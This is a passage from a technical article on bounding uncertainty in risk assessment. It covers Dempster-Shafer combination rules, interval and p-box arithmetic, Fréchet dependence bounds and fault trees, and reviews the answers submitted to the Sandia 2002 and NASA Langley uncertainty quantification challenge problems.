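Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the combined evidence apparently makes it certain that the patient has a tumour, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely. Sentz and Ferson get the same result for two experts who disagree about which component caused a system failure.

Another criticism, made in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, is that the rule has "dictatorial power". A small change to the example produces such an effect. Suppose the first doctor gives 0.7 to meningitis and 0.3 to "meningitis or tumour", while the second gives 0.9 to concussion and leaves 0.1 on all three diseases. The conflict is 0.9, and rescaling gives the first doctor's 0.7 and 0.3 again, so the second doctor has no influence on the result despite being nearly sure of concussion.

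### Replies to the objection

One reply, which a 2005 paper by Haenni made prominent, is that the inputs are at fault. The first doctor gives concussion a probability of zero, treating it as impossible, and the second does the same for meningitis. If both are right, a tumour is the only disease left. Multiplying the two probability distributions and rescaling the result, as in Bayes' rule, gives the same answer. But few doctors would mean that the other disease is impossible. If each moves 0.01 from their favoured disease to the other doctor's, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion just under 0.5 each and the tumour 0.005.

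This reply explains the result, but it also shows how sensitive the rule is to small changes in its inputs. Shifting each doctor's opinion by 0.01, a much finer distinction than most experts could justify, moved the tumour from certain to very unlikely. In a safety assessment, a zero from one source can rule out an accident cause that is almost certain according to another. An analyst who uses the rule should at least report K next to the result.

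Yager's rule keeps the products but omits the division. It moves the conflicting mass K to the set of all possibilities, where it counts as ignorance. The tumour then has a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of 1. As Sentz and Ferson note, this belief is lower than the 0.01 that each doctor gave, which can also seem odd. The result reflects how little the two opinions establish together, but it may be useless. If A's interval for barrier 2 stopped at 0.019, Yager's rule would return the full range from 0 to 1, although both sources put the failure probability at no more than 0.05. Inagaki's rule adds a parameter that sets how much of the conflict becomes ignorance, and includes Yager's and Dempster's rules as special cases. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing the parameter's value.

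Shafer introduced discounting, which reduces the weight of doubtful sources before they are combined. The analyst chooses a rate α for each source, multiplies all its masses by 1 − α and moves the remainder to the set of all possibilities. With α = 0.1 for both doctors, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a belief of 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01. For highly conflicting sources, Shafer proposed averaging the discounted beliefs instead of applying Dempster's rule.

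The discount rates need a basis because the result in the running example depends on them. If the analyst discounts A and B by 0.2 each and applies Dempster's rule, the belief that the system meets the limit is 0.8 and the plausibility is 1. The belief equals the reliability that the analyst assigned to A, and changing B's discount rate wouldn't affect it.

Dubois and Prade replace overlaps with unions, which requires only that at least one source is right. Combining the doctors' opinions this way gives "meningitis or concussion" a mass of 0.9801 and a tumour a plausibility of about 0.02. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for a belief-function software package, gives the same plausibilities. However, unions can weaken evidence on which the sources agree. Ferson and colleagues credit Jon Helton with an example in which two sources each put a mass of 0.5 on the interval from 0 to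 1 and the other 0.5 on all numbers. The combined mass on the interval is only 0.25.

For the original two doctors, the beliefs and plausibilities are:

| Rule | Tumour | Meningitis (same for concussion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster's rule | 1 | 0 |
| Yager's rule | 0.0001 to 1 | 0 to 0.9999 |
| Dempster's rule after discounting both by 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| Unions | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.99 |
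| Equal mixture | 0.01 | 0.495 |

The choice of combination rule also affects answers to the shared test problems from Sandia's 2002 workshop. Hall and Lawry's *Random Set Analysis of System Response Given Uncertain Parameters* discusses averaging, Dempster's rule and the union version of Dempster's rule for these problems.

### When to leave the sources separate

The analyst can also run the whole calculation once per source. With source A, the probability of harm lies between 0.0001 and 0.0008, so the system meets the limit. With source B, it lies between 0.0002 and 0.002, so the verdict is undetermined. Unlike the merged results in the first table, these separate results show a regulator that the case for compliance depends on A, and the regulator can then ask for evidence that A is reliable.

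Analysts should keep disagreement visible in this way whenever the choice of rule changes the verdict and they have no independent grounds for choosing. They should also do so when the intersection is empty or K is close to 1, since at least one source is probably wrong and no formula can identify which. Sentz and Ferson advise reconsidering whether to combine the sources at all once Yager's rule assigns a large mass to ignorance. Conflict matters less in some other tasks. For example, they say Dempster's rule may be suitable despite conflicting readings when two sensors cover mostly different areas and help an operator rank targets.

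The sources may also have measured different things. If A tested new valves on a bench and B counted failures of worn valves in service, both can be right, and neither the intersection nor the envelope of their results is the right thing to compare with the limit. The analyst has to find out which condition the limit applies to and use the evidence for that condition.

The number of separate runs grows quickly when many inputs have rival estimates. Three inputs with five estimates each already require 125 analyses. To avoid running them all, the analyst can calculate with the envelopes first. If the resulting bounds stay below the limit, and at least one estimate for each input is right, the disagreements don't affect the verdict, so the separate runs are unnecessary.

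## Carrying the bounds through a risk model

Once every input has bounds, the analyst calculates the bounds on the risk. For the two barriers, this meant multiplying the bounds on their failure probabilities, which assumes that the barriers fail independently. Without that assumption, the upper bound on the probability of harm rises from 0.002 to 0.04.

### Arithmetic with intervals

Interval arithmetic works out the lowest and highest possible result of each operation. Suppose one probability lies between a₁ and a₂ and another between b₁ and b₂:

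| Operation | Lowest result | Highest result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | a₁ + b₁ | a₂ + b₂ |
| Subtraction | a₁ − b₂ | a₂ − b₁ |
| Multiplication | a₁ × b₁ | a₂ × b₂ |
| Division (if b₁ is above 0) | a₁ / b₂ | a₂ / b₁ |

Subtraction and division pair the lower end of one range with the upper end of the other, because the result is smallest when the second number is largest. Multiplication can pair lower with lower and upper with upper only because probabilities are never negative. For the barriers, multiplication gives a range from 0.0001 to 0.002.

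In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) call bounds rigorous if they are certain to contain the true value whenever the input bounds contain theirs, and best possible if no narrower bounds would follow from the same information. The bounds in the barrier result are both, but many longer calculations give bounds that are only rigorous.

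### Masses and p-boxes

Dempster-Shafer structures use the same arithmetic, one pair of focal elements at a time. Suppose a company runs many plants. In half of them barrier 1 fails with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02, and in the other half between 0.02 and 0.04. For barrier 2 the two halves have ranges of 0.01 to 0.02 and 0.02 to 0.05. If the quality of one barrier is unrelated to the quality of the other, the analyst multiplies both the masses and the intervals:

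| Barrier 1 | Barrier 2 | Mass | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0001 to 0.0004 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0002 to 0.001 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0002 to 0.0008 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0004 to 0.002 |

The last two columns are the Dempster-Shafer structure of the result. In the p-box rebuilt from this structure, L is 0.75 and U is 1 at the limit of 0.001, so at least three quarters of the plants meet the limit, and possibly all of them do.

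The analyst first has to cut a p-box with smooth curves into thin horizontal slices. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) starts each slice's interval where U reaches the bottom of the slice and ends it where L reaches the top. For example, the repair times of barrier 1 have a maximum of 10 hours and a mean of 2. U is already 0.8 at 0 hours, and L reaches 0.75 at 8 hours, so the slice from 0.70 to 0.75 becomes the interval from 0 to 8 hours with a mass of 0.05.

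This choice of ends deliberately makes each interval slightly too wide. Ferson and Siegrist call this outward-directed rounding in *Verified computation with probabilities*. Even a precise distribution becomes a thin p-box when a computer stores it in finitely many slices, but the p-box still encloses the original. More slices reduce the excess width. Two inputs with 100 slices each produce 10,000 pairs, which the analyst can round outward to 100 intervals before the next operation.

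### When the model is a program

Many risk models are black boxes, computer programs that an analyst can run but not rearrange. Nested sampling works for any of them. NAFEMS's *Uncertain Knowledge*, a challenge problem for engineers who use simulation, describes it as an outer loop that samples the epistemic uncertainties and an inner loop that samples the aleatory ones. For the barriers, the outer loop picks a pair of failure probabilities, say 0.02 and 0.03. The inner loop holds them fixed, simulates many demands and counts how often both barriers fail. The analyst repeats this for many pairs and takes the lowest and highest results as bounds. The outer draws only search the intervals, so how often a result appears does not indicate how likely it is.

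Nesting the two loops multiplies the amount of computation. Estimating a probability near 0.001 to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 simulated demands, so 1,000 outer draws require 100 million. In their dike analysis, Helton and colleagues repeated the inner simulation for each of 10,256 sets of inputs. This is feasible for a short formula but not for a program that takes an hour per run.

Sampled bounds can be narrower than the true ones but, apart from noise in the inner loop, never wider. If an analyst draws 100 random pairs for the barriers, there is about an 80% chance that none gives a probability of harm above 0.0019, although the true upper bound is 0.002. This error is small with two inputs, but with ten, the chance that a random draw puts every input in the worst tenth of its range is one in ten billion. Adding all combinations of endpoints solves the problem if the risk only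 rises or only falls as each input increases, but the endpoints miss a worst case that lies inside a range.

The alternative is to use an optimisation program to search for the lowest and highest output within each cell, meaning each combination of slices. Iskandar demonstrates this on a decision about how many imported animals to test for disease. Four uncertain inputs with 20 slices each give 160,000 cells, and he evaluates the expected loss at the 16 corners of each. With 20 inputs and only five slices each, there would be about 95 trillion cells, and a model whose extremes are not known to fall at the corners needs two searches in every cell. Iskandar suggests running only a sample of the cells or replacing the model with a fast approximation. If only a sample is run, the bounds are no longer guaranteed, and an approximation keeps the guarantee only if the analyst adds firm bounds on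 its error. A search that stops at a local peak also understates the upper bound. This error is dangerous when judging compliance, because the missing part of the range may lie above the limit.

### Barriers that fail together

One flood can disable two backup generators if they are side by side. Ferson and Siegrist give New Orleans and Fukushima as examples where engineers learned this too late. Ferson and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fault tree handbook for the observation that such common causes can often outweigh random hardware failures.

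If an analyst knows the two failure probabilities, p1 and p2, but nothing about dependence, the Fréchet bounds apply:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p1, p2).

The upper bound holds because both barriers can't fail more often than either one does. For the lower bound, the probability that at least one fails is p1 + p2 − P(both fail), and this can't exceed 1. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter bounds are possible without information about dependence. When p1 and p2 are intervals, the analyst puts their lowest values into the lower bound and their highest values into the upper one:

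| Dependence between the failures | Probability of harm | Limit of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.0001 to 0.002 | undetermined |
| Perfect (as much overlap as possible) | 0.01 to 0.04 | exceeded |
| Opposite (as little overlap as possible) | 0 | met |
| Positive or independent | 0.0001 to 0.04 | undetermined |
| Negative or independent | 0 to 0.002 | undetermined |
| Unknown | 0 to 0.04 | undetermined |

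Under perfect dependence, the system exceeds the limit by a factor of at least ten, even if both barriers are as good as the evidence allows. The weaker barrier then adds no protection, because it fails whenever the better one does.

Engineers can often say that dependence is positive, for instance because the barriers share a manufacturer and a repair history. The probability of harm is then at least p1 × p2, so the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.0001. But the upper bound stays at 0.04, so this doesn't help to show compliance. Negative dependence would help, and it does occur, for example when one of two redundant systems always responds first to a given kind of event and so wears out faster than the other.

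A bound on the strength of the dependence is more useful than its sign. Record each barrier as 1 when it fails and 0 when it works, and let r be the correlation between the two records. Then

P(both fail) = p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

At the midpoints of the intervals, 0.025 and 0.03, the system meets the limit when the correlation r is 0 and exceeds it when r is 0.01. If the analyst knows only that r lies between 0 and 0.1, the bounds on harm are 0.0001 and 0.0063. When failures are rare, there are too few records to rule out correlations this small.

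The formula also needs a safeguard, because some correlations are impossible. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) shows that events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 can only have a correlation between −0.327 and 0.763. With a correlation of −1, the formula would return a negative probability. For any correlation outside the possible range, the paper uses the corresponding Fréchet bound instead.

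Studying the common cause itself is often easier. Suppose both barriers depend on one power supply and otherwise fail independently. If engineers can show that the supply's probability of failing on demand is at most 0.0005, the probability of harm is at most about 0.0025, far below the Fréchet bound of 0.04. This analysis requires knowledge of how the system works. Ferson and colleagues give the example of wildfires started by exploding rocket boosters, where wind and humidity depend on each other and the analyst would have to learn meteorology or hire a meteorologist.

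A fault tree builds the failure of a system from component failures joined by "and" and "or", and dependence usually matters much more at an "and" than at an "or". In one example, a pressure tank ruptures if the tank itself is defective, if a relay fails, or if a pressure switch and at least one of three other components fail. Using single values for the component probabilities, Ferson and colleagues get a rupture probability of 0.000035 per demand under independence and a range of 0.00003 to 0.00014 with no assumption about dependence. Nearly all of this change comes from the "and". The probability that the switch and at least one of the other three components fail together is about 0.000000016 under independence, but could be as high as 0.0001 without that assumption. An "or" is less sensitive because the probability that at least one of two events happens lies between the larger of their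 probabilities and their sum.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues give the components intervals. The upper bound for the tank is then 0.000041 under independence, which meets a requirement of 0.0001, and 0.00019 with unknown dependence, which leaves it undetermined whether the requirement is met. Ferson and colleagues conclude that analysts should make no assumption about dependence by default. That is right for any "and" that affects whether the requirement is met, provided analysts still assume independence where the engineering supports it, since the bounds would otherwise be wider than the evidence warrants.

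### Errors that go together

Two barriers can fail independently on every demand while the estimates of their failure probabilities are wrong in the same direction. This happens if one faulty test rig measured both barriers. It also happens in a forecast of AI-enabled harm if the same experts misjudged every step in the same direction. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues call dependence between the events the lower level and dependence between the uncertain probabilities the upper level. They report that analysts generally assume independence at the upper level and that few discuss it.

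With plain intervals, dependent errors can't widen the result, since interval arithmetic already allows every input to be at its worst at once. Dependence matters when the inputs have distributions or several masses. For example, uniform distributions on the two barrier intervals gave a 26% chance of breaking the limit, assuming independent errors. The chance rises to 38% if the errors are perfectly dependent, so that both values are equally far up their ranges, and falls to zero if the errors are opposite. All three calculations assume that the barriers fail independently.

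Even the range from 0 to 38% is too narrow. The chance reaches 62.5% if every value of barrier 2 above 0.025 is paired with a value of barrier 1 above about 0.021, the highest of one with the lowest of the other, so that as many pairs as possible end up just over the limit. Ferson and Siegrist therefore warn against varying a correlation coefficient from −1 to +1 and treating the results as bounds. In their own example, two quantities are each uniform between 1 and 25. The chance that their sum is below 10 is about 5% if they are independent but could be as high as one third if they are not. Zero correlation doesn't imply independence either, and knowing that the correlation is zero narrows the bounds on this sum very little.

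Unknown dependence at the upper level also changes the result for the company's plants. The four masses of 0.25 came from assuming that the quality of barrier 1 is unrelated to that of barrier 2. Without this assumption, the masses can take any values that leave half the plants in each range of each barrier. The mass on the worst combination, the only one that can break the limit, could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the share of plants certain to meet the limit falls from 75% to 50%.

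This is a small linear program, a search for the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. Iskandar uses the same approach for larger models, where the masses of all cells are unknown and only the totals for each input are fixed. *Probability bound analysis (2020)*, an earlier paper on health-economic models, called dependence in black-box models an open problem. In Iskandar's animal-testing example, the upper bound on the chance of an expected loss above 3 million is 0.477 when all inputs are independent. It rises to 0.525 when the dependence between the disease inputs and the test's accuracy is unknown. This effect is modest compared with that of event dependence on the two barriers. One of his results is slightly off, because dropping the independence assumption for the two measures of test accuracy lowers the upper bound from 0.477 to 0.475, and exact bounds can't narrow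 when an analyst drops an assumption. The difference is small enough to be numerical error, but it shows that computed bounds need checking before anyone calls them guaranteed.

### What "independent" means for bounds

With precise probabilities, an analyst can define independence as P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), or by saying that learning B leaves the probability of A unchanged. Each definition implies the other. This equivalence breaks down when probabilities have only bounds, because a condition on the bounds doesn't fix what happens between them. Ferson and colleagues discuss four notions from work by Couso and colleagues, listed here from strictest to loosest:

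- **Repetition independence:** the barriers share one unknown failure probability, and they fail independently.
- **Strong independence:** each barrier has its own failure probability, every combination within the bounds is possible, and the barriers fail independently.
- **Epistemic independence:** learning whether one barrier failed doesn't change the bounds for the other. The true probability for barrier 2 could still rise from 0.02 to 0.05 when barrier 1 fails, because both values lie within its bounds.
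- **Random-set independence:** the masses of each pair of focal elements multiply, and the values inside a pair can combine in any way.

Each notion of independence allows every joint distribution that the stricter ones allow. The calculation by pairs uses random-set independence, so its bounds also hold under the other three, though they are sometimes too wide. For the two barriers, strong and random-set independence give the same bounds on harm, 0.0001 to 0.002, so epistemic independence must give them too.

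Strong independence and random-set independence give different upper bounds on the probability that exactly one barrier fails. Under strong independence, the bound is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.086. Under random-set independence, barrier 1 has a mass of 0.01 on "fails", 0.96 on "works" and 0.03 on the undivided set of both. Barrier 2 has masses of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04 on the same sets. Exactly one failure is ruled out only when the masses on "fails" are combined or the masses on "works" are combined, so its plausibility is 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 − 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.0879. This bound is slightly higher than the one under strong independence, so it is the more cautious choice here.

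### Variables that appear twice

Suppose an analyst knows nothing about barrier 1's failure probability p and wants the probability that the barrier fails on one demand and works on the next. This is p(1 − p). Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] × [0, 1] = [0, 1], but the true range is 0 to 0.25. The computed interval is too wide because the calculation allows p to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second.

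Rewriting the formula so that each variable appears only once removes the problem. For example, p(1 − p) can be rewritten as 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², which gives the exact range. The probability that at least one barrier fails is p1 + p2 − p1p2. Interval arithmetic on this expression gives 0.018 to 0.0899, but the equivalent 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) gives the exact range of 0.0199 to 0.088.

Some expressions are hard to rewrite, such as (a + b)^a in the Sandia test problems. The analyst can then split the intervals into pieces, calculate with each piece and take the envelope of the results. For p(1 − p), ten pieces lower the upper bound from 1 to 0.30, and a hundred lower it to 0.255. The bounds stay rigorous throughout. More refined algorithms split only the regions that might contain an extreme. In general, finding the best possible bounds is NP-hard, which means that on the hardest problems, the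 computation needed by every known method grows explosively with problem size. Rigorous but wider bounds need only about four calculations per interval, according to Ferson and colleagues.

With masses, a repeated variable can make the result too narrow. Suppose each plant uses valves from a single batch for both barriers, so that the probability of harm is p². Half the batches have p between 0.01 and 0.02, and the other half between 0.02 and 0.04. Up to half the plants could then have a probability of harm above 0.0008. An analyst who multiplies p by itself as if its two appearances were independent puts a mass of only 0.25 on the worst combination, and so concludes that at most a quarter of the plants could exceed 0.0008. Making no assumption about how the two appearances depend on each other gives the correct value of one half.

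### Software and recent methods

Two open packages for the programming language Julia cover most of these calculations. ProbabilityBoundsAnalysis.jl does arithmetic with p-boxes, and UncLogic.jl, which accompanies the paper by Miralles-Dolz and colleagues, handles fault trees with known, partly known or unknown correlations. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler (2021)* presents a tool that lets a programmer define a p-box by using intervals as the parameters of a distribution, for example a normal distribution with a mean between −1 and 1. The analyst should check which dependence each tool assumes by default.

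Recent work tries to make propagation computationally practical for larger models. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) handles random variables, p-boxes and intervals in one calculation and tests the method on systems that change over time. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) carries bounds through a neural network layer by layer. It allows the masses to be intervals and puts lower and upper bounds on the dependence between inputs. This gives a guaranteed range for the probability that the network's output violates a safety property, which sampling can't provide. The guarantee covers only inputs that fit the stated bounds, so it depends on how accurately the analyst has described the conditions in which the network will operate.

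## The Sandia challenge problems

An analyst makes many choices in turning evidence into final bounds, such as how to merge sources and how to search a range for its extremes. Two careful analysts can therefore get different bounds from the same evidence. Sandia tested how large these differences are at its workshop in Albuquerque on 6 and 7 August 2002, where researchers from rival schools discussed the same small problems. A special issue of a reliability journal, with 22 papers, followed in 2004. *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*, by Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues, compared the answers.

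The organisers reasoned that a dispute about the meaning of probability is purely philosophical if people on different sides still reach the same answers, but that analysts have to choose a method if the answers differ enough to change a decision. They kept the problems simple so that heavy computing would not deter anyone, and they write that they did not know which outcome to expect.

### The problems

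Most of the problems ask what an analyst can say about y = (a + b)^a, where a and b are positive and independent and the formula itself is certain. The versions differ in what the analyst knows about a and b:

| Problem | Information about a | Information about b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | one interval | one interval |
| 2 | one interval | intervals from four sources |
| 3 | intervals from three sources | intervals from four sources |
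| 4 | one interval | lognormal, with an interval for each parameter |
| 5 | intervals from three sources | lognormal, with parameter intervals from three sources |
| 6 | one interval | lognormal, with known parameters |

Problems 2, 3 and 5 each have three variants. The sources' intervals are nested in variant a, all share some values in variant b, and include some that contradict each other in variant c. The problem statement calls the sources equally credible but does not explain what follows from that.

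Oberkampf and colleagues discouraged participants from adding assumptions and asked them to state any they made. They published no solutions. In their view, problem 1 is straightforward, but nobody can prove that an answer to problems 2 to 6 is the only correct one.

### Problem 1 and its wrong answers

In problem 1, a lies between 0.1 and 1 and b between 0 and 1. The correct range for y is 0.692 to 2. The upper end is easy to find by setting both a and b to 1, but two common shortcuts give the wrong lower end.

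Plain interval arithmetic first gives a range of 0.1 to 2 for a + b, then raises that range to a power between 0.1 and 1. The smallest result is 0.1 to the power 1, or 0.1, which would require a to be 0.1 inside the brackets and 1 in the exponent. Because the calculation counts the uncertainty about a twice, its range of 0.1 to 2 contains every possible value but is far too wide.

Checking only the corners uses the same value of a in both places. The four combinations of endpoints give:

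- a = 0.1 and b = 0: y = 0.794
- a = 0.1 and b = 1: y = 1.010
- a = 1 and b = 0: y = 1
- a = 1 and b = 1: y = 2

The lowest of these is 0.794, but the true minimum lies between two corners. Since y rises with b, the minimum is at b = 0, where y = a^a. The logarithm of this is a × ln a, and its slope, ln a + 1, is zero at a = 1/e, or about 0.368, where y is 0.692. If a system failed whenever y dropped below 0.75, an analyst who checked only the corners would wrongly conclude that failure was impossible.

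Two of the papers contain this mistake and give a range of 0.79 to 2. Helton and two co-authors sampled a and b at random and found values from 0.7 to 1.98, slightly short of the true range at both ends. Nearly everyone else who answered got 0.692 to 2, using very different methods.

Random sampling avoids double counting because each draw fixes one value of a and uses it wherever a appears. Ferson and colleagues warn that the problem can return when one team's simulation output becomes another team's input.

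### Agreement on distributions

From problem 2 onwards, many participants gave bounds on the whole distribution of y, as p-boxes or as belief and plausibility. Where the organisers could compare numbers, the answers usually agreed to two or three decimal places. The schools had mostly calculated the same quantities under different names and with different graphs.

Problem 2c shows what that was. Here a again lies between 0.1 and 1, and the four sources for b partly contradict each other. Nearly all the participants who gave distributions used an equal mixture, so each source received a mass of 0.25:

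| Interval for b | Mass | Resulting interval for y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.956 to 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.930 to 1.7 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.756 to 1.4 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.692 to 2 |

No interval for y lies entirely above 1.5, but three of the four extend above it, so the probability that y exceeds 1.5 is between 0 and 0.75.

The agreement between the answers depends on using a mixture of the sources. Participants read "equally credible" as an instruction to average, which is justified only if b actually varies. The close match therefore shows that the methods for propagating bounds are equivalent once the sources are merged in the same way, but not that averaging was the right way to merge them.

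The remaining differences were mostly computational. Hall and Lawry got distributions with noticeably heavier right tails for problems 4 and 5, apparently because they divided the inputs into pieces differently. In problem 3, the answers Helton and his co-authors got by sampling stopped just short of y = 2. The organisers note that this could matter if 2 were a flashpoint.

### Disagreement on expected values

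Some participants gave bounds on the expected value of y, meaning its long-run average, instead of its distribution. Kozine and Utkin, and De Cooman and Troffaes, worked with general theories of imprecise probability. Ferson and Hajagos used p-boxes, and Helton's group used evidence theory. These are some of their answers:

| Problem | Kozine and Utkin | De Cooman and Troffaes | Ferson and Hajagos | Helton's group |
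| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 to 2.0 | 0.692 to 2.0 | 0.692 to 2 | none |
| 2c | 0.93 to 1.52 | 0.692 to 2.0 | 0.83 to 1.73 | none |
| 3b | 0.964 to 1.418 | 1.049 to 1.116 | 0.82 to 1.44 | none |
| 3c | 1.187 to 1.242 | 0.692 to 2.0 | 0.946 to 1.25 | none |
| 4 | 0.859 to 1.108 | 1.010 to 4.080 | 0.994 to 4.416 | 1 to 3.7 |
| 6 | 1.019 to 2.776 | 1.059 to 2.868 | 1.052 to 2.89 | 1.05 to 3 |

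In problem 2c, the answers differ because the sources were combined in different ways. Ferson and Hajagos used the mixture, averaging the four lower ends for y to get 0.83 and the four upper ends to get 1.73. De Cooman and Troffaes treated each interval as certain to contain b and took the intersection. The intersection is empty, so they used the envelope of all sources instead. This is the interval from 0 to 1, which gives the same result as in problem 1. Kozine and Utkin's method requires a numerical credibility for each source, which the problem did not provide, so they supplied their own. If a rule limited the expected value of y to 1.6, Kozine and Utkin's answer would comply, and the other two would not settle whether the limit is met.

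In Problem 3, the result changes abruptly when the rule switches from intersection to envelope. In variant 3b, all sources for a share the values from 0.5 to 0.6 and all sources for b share the single value 0.6, so De Cooman and Troffaes got a range only 0.07 wide. In variant 3c, the sources contradict each other, so the rule switches to the envelope and the range is 1.3 wide, about 24 times as wide as Kozine and Utkin's range for the same problem.

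Problems 4 and 6 have only one source per input, so aggregation can't explain the gaps there. The organisers considered whether participants had cut off the tails of the lognormal distribution at different points, made numerical errors or assumed different kinds of independence, but they didn't resolve the matter. Differences in the kind of independence assumed and in the strictness of the methods should have produced ranges that lie inside one another, but few of them do.

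A direct calculation explains part of it. In problem 4, the mean μ of ln b lies between 0 and 1, and its standard deviation σ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. When a = 1, y is 1 + b, and the expected value of a lognormal b is e^(μ + σ²/2). With μ and σ at their highest values, the expected value of y is 1 + e^1.125 = 4.080, which is De Cooman and Troffaes's upper end. Setting a, μ and σ to their lowest values confirms their lower end as well. The wider range from Ferson and Hajagos encloses the correct one. The upper end of 3.7 from Helton's group is too low, probably because random draws rarely put a, μ and σ near their highest values together.

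Kozine and Utkin's upper end of 1.108 can't be right for the problem as stated, because even the smallest allowed μ and σ give an expected value of 2.005 when a is 1. Truncating the distribution's tail could explain their upper end of 2.776 in problem 6, where the correct value is 2.868, but it can't explain 1.108, because with σ = 0.1 there is hardly any tail. The theory they used is designed to give guaranteed bounds, yet their range leaves out most of the possible values, and someone who read only their paper would have had no warning of this.

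The participants also disagreed about the form of the answer. For an uncertain expected value, most gave an interval. For problem 5, Helton and his co-authors gave probability distributions and Dempster-Shafer structures, which also indicate how strongly the evidence supports different parts of the range. The organisers regard this difference as more basic than the numerical ones.

### The mass-spring-damper problem

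The other system is a cart on a spring, with a damper to slow it and an oscillating force pushing it back and forth. Participants had to describe the magnification factor D, the amplitude of the cart's steady motion divided by the displacement that a constant force of the same size would cause:

D = k / √((k − mω²)² + (cω)²)

Here m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring, c the damping and ω the frequency of the force. When k is close to mω², the system is near resonance and only the damping limits D. The problem also gave an interval for the size of the force, but this cancels out of the ratio. The mass had a known triangular distribution. The frequency and the stiffness had triangular distributions with uncertain parameters. Three sources gave the damping as 5 to 10, 15 to 20, and exactly 25.

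Five papers described the distribution of D, and their graphs looked broadly alike. Berleant and Zhang's bounds and Tonon's both implied that D is never below 1 and must sometimes exceed 2. Ferson and Hajagos's bounds were slightly wider, so D could sometimes be below 1 and might always be below 2. Red-Horse and Benjamin's bounds were much wider. They calculated D for every combination of estimates and then merged the results, while the other groups merged the estimates for each input before calculating D. The organisers suspect that this difference in method caused the wider bounds.

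Helton's group drew 50 possible distributions, which suggested that D has only a very small chance of exceeding 4. The other papers' bounds allowed a chance of about 0.1. With nearly 1,000 distributions, the sampled results spread towards those bounds, and D could be less than 1 or more than 7. If a rule had limited the chance of exceeding 4 to 0.05, the first 50 distributions would have suggested compliance, but the bounds would have left compliance undetermined.

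### How much the agreement proves

Participants discussed their answers at the workshop before most of them finished their papers, so the exercise was not a blind test. One presenter who had interpreted the repeated variable *a* differently adopted the majority view. Only three papers answered every problem, and two of those had authors who had helped write the problems. The organisers concede that participants' choice to attend may have guaranteed some consensus.

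Seven of the 22 papers did not answer any of the problems. Several of these dealt with related topics, but Yakov Ben-Haim declined because he holds that nobody can usefully model uncertainty apart from the decision it is meant to inform. Roger Cooke called the problems "bizarre" and said that experts' subjective probabilities would be enough for any real problem. Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, who argue that probability distributions can represent any realistic uncertainty, answered problem 1 but added information to do so. Jane Booker and Laura McNamara also added information to some of their answers, by imagining further rounds of questions to the experts.

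Because of these refusals, the results can't show whether Bayesian analysts would have reached different verdicts. The close agreement was among people who had already accepted bounds as a sensible form of answer. The organisers say that the consensus does not include many probabilists.

By the organisers' own account, the problems also left out much of what makes real assessments difficult:

- **Dependence.** All inputs were independent, although participants pointed out that common causes may be the rule in engineering. Even independence was ambiguous. The wording matched epistemic independence, but several groups multiplied masses, which assumes random-set independence. Fetz and Oberguggenberger showed that the choice can change some answers substantially. In problem 2c it matters little: the lower end of the mixture's expected value is 0.834 if a may vary with the source for b and 0.840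 if a has one fixed value.
- **Model-form uncertainty.** Both formulas were certain. In many prominent risk analyses, the organisers write, the model may be the most uncertain part.
- **A decision.** No problem had a limit or a requirement. The organisers wanted to concentrate the discussion, and in some fields analysts avoid bias by keeping the modelling separate from its regulatory consequences.

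The exercise had no limit, so it could show how far the answers differed but not whether the differences mattered. Sandia set another challenge in 2014, on validating models. NASA also began a series of challenges closer to engineering practice.

### NASA's first two challenges

In January 2013, NASA's Langley Research Center invited more than 100 specialists in uncertainty quantification, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's results, to take part in a challenge. Eleven groups accepted, and *The NASA Langley UQ Challenge* (Crespo, 2016) summarises their answers. The system was a scaled-down, remotely piloted aircraft with a flight controller, and the uncertain inputs included actuator failures and loss of control effectiveness. *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (2026), which still uses part of this challenge as a benchmark, lists five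 of the inputs. One is a constant with an unknown value between 0 and 1. Another follows a beta distribution with a mean between 0.6 and 0.8 and a variance between 0.02 and 0.04.

The groups had to use observations to refine the inputs, rank the inputs by importance, calculate ranges for a performance measure and for the failure probability, study the extreme cases and improve the design. They could also choose four of 17 inputs, and NASA then gave them narrower information about those four. The rankings varied considerably, so groups asked for information about different inputs and continued from different starting points. Crespo calls this a cascading effect. The final range depended on every earlier decision, including the calibration method and the number of simulations.

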